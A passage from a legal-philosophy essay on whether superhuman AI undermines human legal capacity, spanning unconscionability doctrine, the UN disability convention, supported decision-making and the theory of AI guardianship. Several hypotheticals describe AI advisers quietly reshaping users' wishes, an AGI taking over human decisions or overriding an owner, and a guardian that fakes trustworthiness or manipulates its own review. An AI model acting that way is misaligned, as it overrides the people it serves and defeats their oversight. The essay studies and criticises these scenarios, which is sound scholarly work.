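A more basic difficulty is that these doctrines could not separate one deal with a superhuman mind from another. The Amadios' disadvantage was special because most of the bank's customers could read what they signed. If every human is at a similar disadvantage in every deal with an AI system, every customer would meet the first element of an Australian claim. They would also meet the second, since every firm knows that its negotiator is far better than the person it is dealing with. In Canada, every customer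 could likewise plead cognitive asymmetry. Courts would then have to cancel nearly all contracts with AI systems or judge each contract by its terms alone.

French law already judges the bargain when land is sold. Under a rule with Roman roots, a seller who receives less than five-twelfths of a property's value can have the sale cancelled within two years, and the court does not consider how clever either party was. For a farm worth 1,000,000, the limit is about 416,667, so an owner who accepted 400,000 would succeed. The buyer could keep the farm only by raising the total price to 900,000. A superhuman negotiator would know the rule and avoid it by offering slightly more than the limit, such as 420,000.

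Land is also an easy case, because a valuer can say what it is worth. No market price reflects the thousands of interacting clauses in the café owner's lease. To decide whether the lease was unfair, a judge would first have to understand what the clauses do, and would probably need another AI system to explain them.

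## The view that legal capacity belongs to everyone, whatever their ability

A court can cancel the café owner's lease without asking whether she had the mental ability to sign it. Judges still ask that about people with dementia, psychosis or learning disabilities, and may let someone else decide for them. Many disability lawyers and campaigners want judges to stop asking it about anyone. They hold that legal capacity comes with being human, so nobody can lose it by choosing badly or failing to understand a document.

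On this view, the café owner's legal capacity does not depend on her ability, so it would stay the same however much better the landlord's AI system was at reading leases. That protects her well against anyone who wants to take over her decisions. But it does not reduce the landlord's advantage in bargaining, and her signature would still bind her.

### Article 12 and General Comment No. 1

The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in 2006. By July 2017, 174 states had ratified it, as Scholten and Gather report in *Adverse consequences of article 12 of the UN Convention* (2017). Article 12 requires these states to recognise that disabled people "enjoy legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". The states must also give disabled people access to the support they may need to exercise that capacity, and guard against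 abuse.

The wording leaves room for a capacity test that applies to everybody equally. The committee of experts that monitors the convention rejected that reading in *General comment No. 1* (2014), by the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. General comments carry weight but do not bind states as the treaty does. In this one the committee drew four main rules from Article 12:

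- A state may not deny anyone legal capacity because of a diagnosis, an unwise choice or poor decision-making skills.
- Supporters must follow the person's own will and preferences, and the person may refuse support or end it at any time.
- If nobody can find out what an adult wants, even after significant efforts, others must act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences", instead of on the person's best interests.
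- States must abolish substitute decision-making, in which someone else decides for the person. Offering support alongside it is not enough.

In 2014, the UN committee listed three features of substitute decision-making: the person loses legal capacity, even if only for one decision; someone else can appoint the decision-maker, even against the person's will; and decisions are based on the person's supposed best interests. A 2018 corrigendum changed the "and" joining these features to "or", so a system with any one of them now counts. Read literally, that would include an AI agent that the café owner had chosen herself, if it overrode her wishes in her supposed best interests.

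The committee also argued that functional tests discriminate because assessors apply them to disabled people and not to others. It objected that assessors claim to know the inner workings of a person's mind and then deny that person a basic right. Under a diagnostic requirement, such as the one in the Mental Capacity Act, two tenants may both fail to understand a lease, but only the one with an impairment can lose the right to decide whether to sign it. *A key not a straitjacket* (2020) similarly calls psychiatric coercion "wholly discriminatory" because it applies only to people with mental disorders.

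A legislature could answer this by dropping the requirement of a diagnosis and giving everyone the same functional test. Sándor Gurbai, a disability lawyer, argued against that at a 2018 London panel described in *Legal capacity, mental capacity and supported decision-making* (Craigie, Bach and colleagues, 2019). He noted that the committee treats decision-making skill as a protected ground, like race or sex. Denying someone legal capacity for lack of that skill is then direct discrimination. He thinks states have less room to justify this than a neutral rule that disadvantages disabled people more. He acknowledged that the convention itself does not list this ground.

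The discrimination argument depends on comparing some people with others, so the café owner could use it if an enhanced majority tried to restrict everyone else. But a law that barred all humans from signing complicated leases with AI systems would treat them all alike, and the committee accepts that states may limit legal capacity on the same basis for everyone, for instance after bankruptcy. To challenge that law, she would need the committee's other claim, that people have legal capacity "simply by virtue of being human".

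The committee gave little argument for that claim. Craigie and colleagues find it unclear how the committee derived its conclusions from the convention's general principles, since principles such as dignity and independence can support different conclusions. Eilionóir Flynn and Anna Arstein-Kerslake defended the claim more fully in *Legislating Personhood* (2014). They argued that lawmakers had wrongly tied legal personhood to cognitive ability, and that states should recognise everyone as a legal person and then provide whatever support each one needs.

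Tina Minkowitz, a lawyer and survivor of psychiatric treatment who took part in negotiating the convention, has argued that people in a mental health crisis still have a will that others must respect, and that forcing treatment on them can amount to torture. CHRUSP, the campaigning organisation she founded, maintains that international bodies have mostly accepted the convention as a change in human rights norms. However, *Surveying the Geneva impasse* points out that the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a different treaty, decided in the same year that states may, as a last resort, detain people to protect them from serious harm.

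### Understanding in someone else's mind

Michael Bach and Lana Kerzner developed a less absolute version of this view for the Law Commission of Ontario in 2010. They kept a minimum threshold but set it extremely low. A person meets it by acting in a way that at least one other person, who knows them well, can reasonably interpret as expressing a will or intention consistent with who they are. The person must also be able to take reasonable steps to give effect to it.

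Suppose a man with a profound intellectual disability does not speak. He is calm and cheerful whenever his sister takes him to the coast and distressed when they return to the city. She concludes that he wants to live by the sea and arranges a tenancy there. He cannot understand a tenancy agreement, however it is explained. Bach argued at the London panel that the understanding needed for a decision can be in the supporters' minds, as long as the intention behind the decision is the person's own. On this view, the tenancy could be the man's decision.

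If so, it is hard to see why an ordinary adult should need to understand a superhuman lease. The café owner wants premises she can afford and the freedom to leave if she falls ill. An adviser who understands the lease could turn those aims into a decision, and on Bach's account the decision would be hers. But Bach was writing about human supporters, and other people could ask them how they had reached their interpretation.

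### Coma, psychosis and exploitation

A patient in a coma has no present wishes to follow. The committee would rely on earlier instructions or, if there are none, on the best interpretation of what the patient would want. Scott Kim, a psychiatrist and bioethicist on the panel, replied that somebody else still chooses the interpretation and acts on it, so abolishing substitute decision-making only changes its name. He is right that someone else decides, but the rule for deciding still matters. If the patient is a committed Jehovah's Witness, a supporter bound by the patient's values may have to refuse a blood transfusion that a guardian considering only medical interests would accept.

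Psychosis is harder because the patient has wishes and expresses them. Scholten and Gather argue that consent protects well-being and autonomy, meaning the ability to live by one's own conception of a good life. Someone in a severe psychotic episode may damage both by refusing treatment, and may run risks they would never accept when well. Freeman, Kolappa and colleagues (2015), in *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights*, warned that the committee's position threatens disabled people's rights to health, liberty and even life. According to *Best interests, benefit, will and preference*, the mental health lawyer John Dawson sees inconsistencies between rights in the convention itself.

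Graham Morgan, who has a diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia, told the panel that he had been under compulsory treatment in the community for nine years. In that time he had bought a house, got divorced and signed a book contract. He believed he would have killed himself if he had not earlier been detained in hospital. He also cited a 2015 report by HUG, a Scottish Highlands group of mental health service users, in which 87% of the members consulted thought compulsory treatment was sometimes necessary. They were not a random sample, but their views make it hard to claim that patients in general want compulsory treatment abolished.

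The law professor Arlene Kanter defended the committee's approach by replying that states could write disability-neutral laws for emergencies. Rescuers could then pull anyone back from a bridge, whatever their diagnosis. Such laws work when the danger lasts a few minutes. But a person with psychosis may need weeks of treatment, and a neutral law that allowed weeks of compulsory treatment for anyone in danger would also cover mountaineers and cancer patients who refuse chemotherapy.

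Scholten and Gather's defence of consent becomes less secure when superhuman minds are involved. They argue for respecting competent patients partly because a patient normally knows best which treatment will serve her well-being. A sufficiently capable AI system might know this better than any patient, competent or not, and might also know better which choices would fit her conception of a good life. Scholten and Gather could still appeal to the value people place on deciding for themselves, but they would then have to explain why a person in a psychotic episode does not share that interest. Universal legal capacity avoids the problem because it does not depend on people being the best judges of their own good.

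Critics' third worry is exploitation. If an elderly woman with dementia sells her house for half its value, and nobody may treat her as lacking capacity, she loses the usual ground for cancelling the sale. Scholten and Gather add that relying only on support makes undue influence a bigger problem, because her supporter may also want the house. They would keep support but also assess competence, and have someone else decide for people who still can't decide with support.

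The committee accepts that people who rely on support may be at greater risk of undue influence, and lists fear, aggression, threats, deception and manipulation as signs of it. It wants outsiders to be able to challenge a supporter who ignores the person's wishes. A state that abolished capacity tests would depend heavily on reviewing bargains to protect people. Exploitative deals are difficult to pick out when every human is outmatched, and this would matter more without an incapacity defence to fall back on.

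### Ireland, Peru and Colombia

Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015 took full effect in April 2023. It ended wardship, a system dating from 1871 in which a court could take control of nearly all of a person's affairs. People who need help can now appoint an assistant to gather and explain information, or a co-decision-maker who decides jointly with them. If someone cannot decide even with help, a court can appoint a representative to decide for them, which is substitute decision-making under the committee's definition. When Ireland ratified the convention in 2018, it declared that it understood Article 12 to permit such arrangements.

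The Irish Act keeps a functional test but does not require a diagnosis. This removes one source of discrimination, but it also makes the argument from complexity easier to apply, because a healthy café owner who cannot understand a lease written by a superhuman mind could in principle lack the capacity to agree to it.

Peru went much further in September 2018. Legislative Decree 1384 gave disabled adults full legal capacity and ended guardianship on grounds of disability. A person can choose supporters before a notary or a judge, and a judge can appoint them for someone who cannot express a will even after real efforts to communicate with them. Peru accepted nearly all of the committee's position, but its civil code still restricts the capacity of a person in a coma who had not named a supporter in advance, which is the case that critics raise most often.

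Colombia's Law 1996 of 2019 presumes that every adult has legal capacity and forbids new declarations of incapacity based on disability. It lets people make formal support agreements for up to five years. If someone makes a transaction without the support they agreed to use for it, a court can annul it. An ordinary business owner, such as the café owner, might want a similar power. If she could register an agreement never to sign a lease without her adviser, the landlord's system would gain nothing by pressing her late at night until she signed alone.

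Even under a new civil code, banks may refuse disabled people's signatures, and relatives may still decide for them in private. Legal capacity may also be of little use to people who need help to exercise it and can't get that help. In Kiribati, the committee found in 2025 that a lack of support services left families and others making the decisions (findings collected by the International Disability Alliance, 2025).

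### Technological assistance

American states can give support a larger role without abolishing incapacity. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for them, published the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act in 2017. Under section 301, a court may appoint a guardian for an adult who cannot meet basic needs for health, safety or self-care because they cannot evaluate information or make or communicate decisions. This must be true even with suitable support services, technological assistance or supported decision-making. A similar condition applies to conservatorship, which covers property and money.

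The US National Center on Elder Abuse explains that courts may not use either arrangement if less restrictive options would meet the person's needs. The Act's definition of such options includes "appropriate technological assistance", and a Colorado *House Committee of Reference Report* proposed the same words for that state's law. The drafters presumably had in mind pill dispensers, automatic bill payments, speech software and the like, but the phrase does not exclude an AI adviser.

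Fogal and Schwan's distinction between general and specific ability helps explain how a tool can change the result. A golfer in a small office has the general ability to play golf but not the specific ability to play now, which also requires an opportunity. Similarly, the café owner may be generally able to weigh risks and costs but unable to do so with nine hundred interacting clauses in front of her. An adviser that reduces them to five accurate choices gives her the opportunity to use the ability she already has.

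If assessors take a person's tools into account, her capacity depends on her own mind, the difficulty of the decision and the tools she can use. Superhuman counterparties may keep making decisions harder, but she can remain capable as long as her tools improve fast enough. This is the most promising reply to the argument from complexity, because it lets assessors keep a functional test without concluding that everyone fails it.

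However, the café owner could now lose her capacity when a subscription expires or a company withdraws its product. The UN committee wants support to be available to disabled people at little or no cost. The café owner has no disability, so she could not claim support on that basis, even if the economy had become too complicated for her to manage alone. A state that relied on AI advisers to keep its citizens capable would have a strong reason to guarantee everyone access to one.

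She might also refuse the adviser, perhaps because she does not want a company to know so much about her. Under universal legal capacity, her refusal does not affect her legal capacity. Under a literal reading of the Uniform Act, she does not count as unable to decide "even with" technology if she could manage by using it. A judge might still say that assistance she will never accept is not appropriate for her. The Act would also require more than difficulty with one lease, such as a need to prevent serious loss of her property, before a court put her under conservatorship.

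Courts may not look hard for tools, either. Kohn and English (2022), who helped draft the Act, report that judges' use of limited guardianships and protective orders "remains limited and sporadic", although most courts have long been able to order them instead of full guardianship. They conclude that legislatures must create incentives to use these alternatives, because stating a preference for them has not worked.

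### Advice that she cannot check

An adviser can support a person's decision or quietly make it for her. The philosophers Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis compared a good supporter to a prosthesis for thinking, which helps a person with a cognitive disability work out and pursue her own idea of a good life. On this comparison, an AI adviser that negotiates a café owner's lease helps her carry out her will rather than competing with it, as an artificial leg does for a runner.

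Unlike an artificial leg, an adviser can have its own views about what the person should do. Allison McCarthy and Dana Howard have criticised the comparison and argued that support should protect people from domination, meaning unchecked power over their decisions. An adviser could give the café owner excellent advice for years and still dominate her if she had no practical way to question, replace or do without the adviser.

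The café owner does not have to understand every step, just as someone who leaves investments to a fund manager does not. Following the system's advice on the lease can be her own decision if the aims are hers, she knows roughly what she is risking, and the advice would have changed if her aims had. For example, the system should recommend a different lease if she cared more about leaving early than about cheap rent. If it would recommend the same lease whatever she wanted, she is carrying out the system's decision.

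She could test this by telling the adviser that she has changed her mind and seeing whether the advice changes. It is harder for her to tell whether the advice is good. Suppose the adviser answers yes-or-no questions about the lease, such as whether the rent could double within three years, and is wrong 5% of the time. If she cannot judge the answers and rejects one in ten at random, then out of every 100 answers she rejects, on average, 9.5 correct ones and only 0.5 wrong ones.

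A second adviser would help her more, because she could check the first one's advice without understanding the lease. If the second adviser is also wrong 5% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, the two will disagree on 9.5% of questions (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), which she can take to a lawyer. They will both be right on 90.25% of questions and both wrong on 0.25%, so an answer they agree on is wrong in about 1 case in 360.

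The calculation depends on the two advisers making mistakes independently, which may be rare. If both run on the same model, they may make the same mistakes, and in the worst case they always agree and the error rate stays at 5%. The landlord's negotiator might run on that model too. A rule that allowed technology to count towards capacity would therefore need to address who supplies the technology and whether a person can get a separate opinion.

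Similar systems might help people who can no longer speak for themselves. Brian Earp, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers could train a language model on a patient's writing, such as emails, and use it to predict which treatment the patient would choose. A relative could consult the prediction instead of guessing. The prediction might be a better interpretation of the patient's will than an exhausted family could give, but the patient cannot correct it. Calling it the patient's decision would therefore repeat the problem that Kim identified in the case of coma.

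The café owner can correct her adviser, but only by reference to what she now wants, which the adviser may have influenced. After two years of daily conversation, she might care less about independence and more about the security of a long lease. The system's recommendation would match her wishes and change if they changed. A second adviser would judge the lease by the same altered wishes and approve it. The UN committee recommends advance planning so that supporters know what a person wants when that person cannot say. The café owner could use it to check whether her aims have changed, by recording them before she begins to rely on the system and asking a friend to compare them with her choices later. A difference would not prove manipulation, since people change their minds, but it would give her a reason to wait before signing.

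## The view that far better minds may decide for us

An adviser that has gradually shaped the café owner's wishes is not far from deciding for her. If its decisions would be much better than hers, somebody may ask why it should need her agreement at all. The argument for letting it take over starts from a practice that most people accept:

1. Capable people may decide for those who cannot manage their own affairs.
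2. Beside superhuman minds, humans cannot manage their own affairs.
3. Superhuman minds may therefore decide for humans.

Premise 1 is the usual justification for guardianship. Supporters of universal legal capacity reject the premise, so they can reject the argument, but they must also reject guardianship for people with severe dementia. Anyone who accepts guardianship has to find a different flaw in the argument.

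The argument may use "cannot manage" in two senses. A man with advanced dementia cannot manage because he leaves the gas on and pays the same bill four times. The café owner pays her rent and files her taxes, though less well than the landlord's AI system could. If "cannot manage" means failing at such tasks in premise 1 but doing them less well than someone else in premise 2, the conclusion does not follow.

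A defender of takeover can repair the argument by predicting that superhuman minds will make life so complicated that ordinary adults can no longer manage its tasks, as Wikler thought might happen to average people in a society built by enhanced people. Premise 2 then becomes a forecast that could come true. The defender would still have to explain why this failure gives authority to the superhuman minds in particular, especially if they caused it.

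### Mill, Raz, Conly and Brennan

In Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), the rule against paternalism protects only people "in the maturity of their faculties". Mill excluded children and, notoriously, whole peoples under colonial rule. His test for maturity was whether people can improve through conviction and persuasion. Even if a superhuman mind claimed that all humans are immature by its standards, ordinary adults would pass Mill's test, because they can learn from good reasons, including those an AI system gives them. A system that explains things unusually well would have even less excuse for using force.

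The defender can find more support in the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's *The Problem of Authority* (2006), which asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. Raz answers that an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. The café owner, for example, has reason to pay the right amount of tax, and will probably come closer to it by doing what her accountant tells her. A superhuman adviser could pass this test on tax, leases, medicine and much else.

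Raz adds that the matter must be one where getting it right is more important than deciding for oneself. This condition excludes some of the most important choices in life, such as whom to marry, and perhaps whether to keep a café that has been in the family for forty years. His account also concerns directives, which a person receives and then acts on. A guardian instead acts for the person, for example by signing a lease. Even if she would be foolish to ignore the system's instructions, the system would need a further justification for acting without her.

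It is also hard to know whether the test is met. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines whether theories of government still work when the governors are far more intelligent than the governed. He considers Raz's account the most promising route to legitimate AI authority, because people need only assess the authority's record, not its reasoning. But a superhuman authority would change the world in ways that make it hard to tell what would have happened without it. It could also anticipate how people will judge it and shape the results.

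Sarah Conly goes further than Raz in defending force. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she argues that people predictably defeat their own aims, and that the law may stop them even when they know what they are doing. Her best-known example is a ban on cigarettes, since most smokers want long and healthy lives. She allows this hard paternalism only if the interference serves the person's own long-term aims, actually works, and has benefits that outweigh its burdens, and if no more efficient method is available. She was also defending general laws that bind the people who make them, rather than personal guardianship. Still, a superhuman mind would notice many more cases in which people work against themselves. Conly's reasoning could then extend from cigarettes to leases, careers and friendships, limited only by the burdens of interfering.

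Other defenders of hard paternalism set stricter limits. *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism* (Pope, 2003) lists seven conditions, including strong evidence, a significant harm to prevent, a high chance of success and the lack of any less restrictive alternative. The person's interest in making the choice freely must also be weak or irrational. According to Pope, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, the best-known modern opponent of hard paternalism, first held that a person's autonomy always takes priority over her own good. By the end of his four-volume work on the criminal law, Feinberg had conceded that paternalistic reasons always have some weight, though rarely enough to prevail. He compared autonomy to a human and paternalism to a mouse, since humans weigh more than mice but a very fat mouse could outweigh a very premature baby.

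If autonomy has a large but finite weight, a sufficiently large benefit could outweigh it. Conceding this seemed harmless when the paternalists were human officials, because their interference rarely does much good. A superhuman guardian might do an enormous amount of good, possibly enough to outweigh a person's autonomy.

The political philosopher Jason Brennan is concerned with power over others. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he argues that citizens have a right not to be governed incompetently, just as a defendant has a right not to be convicted by jurors who ignored the evidence. He considers letting people vote only if they pass a test of basic political knowledge. If superhuman minds governed much better than any electorate, his principle might rule out every human voter.

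Brennan's argument would not count against the café owner's control of her own lease, because a foolish lease mainly harms her. He also claims only that incompetence takes away people's power over others, not that competence gives anyone a right to rule. This gives some protection against an AI government, but not much, because somebody has to govern, and if every human electorate is incompetent, only superhuman candidates remain.

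### Krook's conservatorship for humanity

In *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), the legal scholar Joshua Krook imagines artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks, placing all humans under a conservatorship for their own good. This happens gradually, without a court order. People first let software choose their music and their dates, then ask it for medical and legal advice. Eventually it seems irrational to make one's own decisions and get worse results, and institutions come to prefer the machine's decisions to any person's.

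Krook presents the AGI's taking over as an existential risk, even though he writes that it would be "entirely justified" because humans would decide worse. He assumes that the AGI acts in humanity's best interests, and argues that the result would still be terrible because no reward can adequately compensate people for losing their autonomy. He compares humans in this future to the "happy slaves" American slaveholders described when defending slavery.

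The comparison is not very fair to the AGI, because slaveholders exploited the people they claimed to care for. Krook also lists the claim about compensation among his assumptions, so he offers no argument to a reader who would trade some autonomy for a much longer life.

Krook's example of a driverless car shows how protection can turn into control. He cites insurance data from Di Lillo and colleagues in which Waymo's driverless cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Much of the case for banning human drivers is about the people they hit, so it doesn't depend on calling drivers incapable. But Krook imagines a car with an AGI that must keep people safe, and that refuses to take its owner to a best friend's birthday party on a wet Sunday night. The car is then acting as her guardian, because it is overriding her decision for her own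 safety.

Krook's main legal example is the singer Britney Spears, who was under a conservatorship from 2008 to 2021. For most of that time her father controlled her finances and much of her life, while she toured the world and performed complicated shows. In June 2021 she told a Los Angeles judge that she wanted her life back, and the court ended the conservatorship that November. Her case shows how much a ward depends on someone outside the arrangement. Spears was heard by a judge who was not herself under conservatorship and had the power to release her, and nobody in Krook's future would be in that judge's position. The case is a poor guide to life under a perfectly benevolent guardian, however, because Spears complained of mistreatment as well as lost freedom.

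### What a court must find

Krook notes that courts treat conservatorship as a last resort. Even if the café owner lacked capacity, a judge could not conclude straight away that somebody else should run her life. The details vary between the American Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act and the Mental Capacity Act in England and Wales, but the law broadly involves six stages:

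1. Incapacity: the person cannot make the decisions in question, even with help. The Uniform Act demands clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities.
2. Need: her inability leaves her exposed to some real harm, such as going without food or losing her savings.
3. No less restrictive alternative: support, a power of attorney or a single court order would not be enough.
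4. A suitable guardian: somebody is available who is eligible, competent and reasonably free of conflicts of interest.
5. Duties to the ward: the guardian must act for her, take account of her wishes and stay within the powers that the court has granted.
6. Review and restoration: the court can supervise or remove the guardian, and must return her authority when the grounds for taking it no longer exist.

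The takeover argument supports only the first stage, and only weakly. Courts assess one person at a time, so a finding that all eight billion humans lack capacity would be a status rule, like the age of majority. The judge would also be human, and if she is fit to decide this question, at least one human can manage a very difficult decision. The defender can fairly reply that capacity depends on the decision, and that people can competently recognise what they are bad at, as when someone who knows nothing about medicine goes to a doctor. But this reply supports a finding about particular decisions, not about people's lives as a whole.

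Need is harder to prove than it looks. The café owner might have a much better life if a superhuman mind made her decisions, but courts do not appoint guardians just because someone would be better off with one. The AI system would have to show that humans would suffer serious harm without a guardian. That might be true in a dangerous enough world, but the harm would then often come from other AI systems, which a court could restrain instead.

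The requirement that there be no less restrictive alternative is harder to meet when the proposed guardian is more capable. A human guardian may be unable to explain a pension to a man with dementia. A superhuman mind should be able to explain most things to a healthy adult, or at least give her good advice. Suppose the café owner's decisions would score 40 out of 100 if she made them alone, 90 if she had the system's advice and could reject it, and 95 if the system decided for her. Advice alone would then provide 50 of the 55 points she would gain from a takeover. She would miss the other five because she sometimes rejects good advice, and taking away her authity to decide in order to gain them would be hard paternalism.

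The gap between advice and control could be wider for people who distrust AI and reject nearly everything it recommends. But the law already allows capable people to ignore their doctors and lawyers, and distrusting a mind that nobody can check is not a sign of impairment.

An AI system would also struggle to qualify as a suitable guardian. In England and Wales, the guardian (called a deputy) must be an adult individual, though a trust corporation can also serve for property and financial affairs. Legislatures could change this. Chesterman (2026) argues in *From Slaves to Synths?* that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but none has to and all should refrain for now. One of his reasons applies well to guardians. If an AI system were responsible for the harm it caused but owned nothing, its victims could not get compensation from it, and the company that built it could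 deny responsibility. The company might also have a conflict of interest, because a guardian that chose the café owner's phone, insurance and bank would be a very profitable product.

A superhuman guardian might do best at the fifth stage. It could know the café owner's wishes in more detail than any relative, never lose her papers and give her affairs constant attention. But under the Uniform Act, a guardian should also involve the ward in decisions and help her develop or regain the ability to manage on her own, which, if done well, would steadily reduce her need for a guardian.

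### Who would review the guardian?

Review and restoration would be the hardest stage for an AI guardian of all humans. Judges, lawyers, doctors and relatives now help to supervise guardians, but if every human were a ward, they would all be under the guardian they were supposed to supervise. Their review would be a formality unless they could still judge the guardian's work, in which case people would be more capable than the finding of universal incapacity implied.

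This dilemma is somewhat overstated, because people can often recognise a bad result they could not have prevented. A patient who could never perform surgery knows when the surgeon has operated on the wrong leg. Human judges could notice if wards were hungry, imprisoned or begging for release. They would be much less likely to notice if the guardian had made everyone slightly poorer than necessary, or had slowly taught people to want what suited it.

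Another AI system could look for such subtle failures. The humans would have to decide which system to believe when the two disagreed, and would have no way of knowing if the two were cooperating. If the second system could remove the guardian, it would be the more powerful of the two, so the question of who supervises it would come up again.

Restoration assumes that a ward may recover. People come out of comas and psychotic episodes, and children grow up, but humans would have lost no ability that they could regain. The gap between them and the AI system would probably widen. Krook expects people's skills to decline as well. He cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. The survey cannot show that AI caused the difference, but if AI does reduce critical thinking, guardianship could cause the incapacity used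 to justify it.

Rost describes the kind of temporary power that a supporter of takeover might prefer. In an emergency, Romans could appoint a dictator for up to six months. In 458 BC, according to the traditional story, Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost points out that such a dictator was only slightly more capable than his fellow citizens, lived among them and would have suffered if he had refused to leave. A superhuman guardian might also step down when asked, but only because it chose to or its designers had made it that way, and humans could not count on being able to remove it.

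### Objections that depend on the guardian's faults

The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote the best-known modern criticism of rule by guardians in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). Guardians would need to know what is good for people and how to achieve it, and have the virtue to use this knowledge for everyone's benefit. Dahl argued that no identifiable group of people has ever come close to meeting these demands.

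Dahl's point about knowledge is much weaker against a superhuman mind. His point about virtue still holds, because a mind can be good at predicting what will benefit people without wanting to benefit them. An AI system could in principle have better motives than any human ruler. But people would need some reason to believe that it did, and a system clever enough to govern them could also appear trustworthy when it was not.

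The political theorist Hélène Landemore, whom Rost discusses, defends democracy by arguing that many people with different perspectives can decide better than a few experts. Her argument concerns groups of humans whose strengths and blind spots vary. If one AI system reliably outperformed every human group, this defence would fail, although democracy might still have other advantages.

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill imagined a good despot of "superhuman mental activity" who made no mistakes and managed everything for a passive people. He objected that the people would stop thinking about matters they could not influence, and that their intelligence and moral character would decline. A better despot makes this worse, since people have less reason to get involved when everything goes well. A superhuman guardian could perhaps prevent the decline by giving its wards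 problems to solve, but these would be supervised exercises, and they would not satisfy wards who cared about running their own lives.

### Being right and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others, but denies that this gives them authority. He calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy, and his reply to the expert in *Democratic Authority* (2008) is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietitian who knows exactly what the café owner should eat has no right to empty the owner's fridge, however good a dietitian she becomes.

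This point of logic holds however intelligent the expert is. But it shows only that the case for takeover needs another premise, which its defenders may have. Most people think a competent stranger may take charge of an unconscious man after a car crash, partly because she knows what to do and he does not. Estlund can answer that the man cannot decide and presumably wants help, which is different from knowing less than she does.

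Estlund's second argument against rule by experts is that people may hold political power over others only if they can justify it in terms that every qualified point of view could accept, and that reasonable people will always disagree about who the wisest rulers are. This argument is more vulnerable than his first, because an AI system's superiority at economics or medicine could become as obvious as the superiority of computers at chess, which hardly anybody now disputes. The argument remains strong on questions of trust and value, since reasonable people could still disagree about whether the system had good values and about how to trade safety against freedom.

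### Why paternalism might wrong a capable person

The philosopher Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, tries to explain what is wrong with paternalism even when it helps. On his account, a paternalist considers her own judgment superior to another person's and substitutes it for his without permission. She treats him as less than an equal participant in social life. Cholbi thinks this is a wrong that can be larger or smaller, depending on which of three abilities she interferes with:

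- recognition, the ability to see something as worth considering at all;
- discrimination, the ability to choose among the things worth considering;
- satisfaction, the ability to carry out what one has chosen.

Suppose the café owner's adviser wants to stop her from signing a bad lease. It might interfere with recognition by hiding every advertisement for premises, so that the idea of moving never occurs to her. It might interfere with discrimination by exaggerating the risks of moving. Or, if she had already decided not to move but tended to give in to persuasive landlords, it might interfere with satisfaction by deleting a landlord's message. Cholbi considers hiding the possibility the worst of the three, because it determines what she can then choose and pursue, and shows the deepest mistrust of her judgment. A guardian that managed her whole life would probably interfere with all three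 abilities every day.

This account applies even when the paternalist is right. Cholbi considers the objection that if someone's judgment really is poor, distrusting it is simply realistic. He replies that rational abilities are by nature fallible, and that respecting them includes respecting them when people use them badly. Like Carter, whom he quotes, he thinks others should stop grading a person's abilities once she has the minimum. If she is below it, they may protect or restore her abilities. A superhuman mind exceeds the café owner's abilities by more than any human paternalist could, but this does not bring her closer to the minimum.

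Cholbi's objection weakens for a different reason. He considers paternalism a serious wrong but allows that a large enough benefit can justify it, and superhuman guardians could offer larger benefits than human ones. They would still have to use the least intrusive method that works, and trying to persuade someone with reasons usually isn't paternalistic. Consent also removes the objection. If the café owner asks the system to handle her leases and can end the arrangement, it is carrying out her judgment rather than replacing it.

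### A benevolent master

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as not being subject to anyone's uncontrolled power to interfere. A slave with a kind master may do as he pleases all his life, but only because the master allows it. Pettit calls this domination. This idea explains what is wrong with Krook's future better than the claim that happy slaves are never really happy, because a ward can be dominated whether or not the ward is happy.

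Superhuman ability weakens Pettit's objection least. For Pettit, people escape domination only if they can effectively control the power over them, for instance by voting officials out or challenging them in court. More intelligence gives a guardian more power to interfere, so an extremely capable one dominates its wards more thoroughly than a human would, however good its intentions.

However, the objection applies to more than takeover. A superhuman mind that could seize control at any moment already has the kind of power that Pettit fears, even if it has never made a decision for anyone. On his view, refusing to appoint it as guardian would not protect people unless something also prevented it from interfering. The landlord's system might therefore dominate the café owner even though she had full legal capacity and signed every document herself. Giving the system legal authority would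 still make her position worse. Without that authority, it wrongs her if it interferes and others may resist it, whereas a guardian could call on courts and police to enforce its decisions. This is a reply to a defender of takeover who argues that, since she is dominated in any case, she may as well have the benefits of guardianship.

### Rost's six conditions

Rost tests a much milder arrangement than guardianship over everyone. In it, a single superhuman system has authority in one field, such as checking whether states comply with a treaty. Human institutions keep control of everything else, can suspend or dissolve the system's role, and must renew its mandate regularly. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. He then applies six conditions, drawn from political theory and AI safety research, that a governing body should meet. When the system is so much more capable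 than its overseers that they can no longer evaluate it independently, he finds the following:

| Condition | What it requires | Rost's result |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Structural failure; needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Citizens can effectively contest decisions | Structural failure; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | The system acts only where lower levels of government cannot cope | Structural failure; better design may help |
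| Institutional resilience | Failures stay limited and others can take over | Structural failure; better design may help |
| Accountability | The system explains itself, answers to someone and faces sanctions | Depends largely on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Humans can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |

Subsidiarity fails because an authority that does everything better keeps gaining new powers. Legislatures may give it new fields after seeing its success, or it may exceed its powers in a crisis and get approval afterwards. The boundaries between fields are also vague, so a system in charge of commercial rents could plausibly claim that it needed to control planning, wages and transport too. Rost thinks courts enforcing a clear mandate might contain this expansion. Depending on one system for everything also creates a problem of resilience, which several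 systems that check one another might solve.

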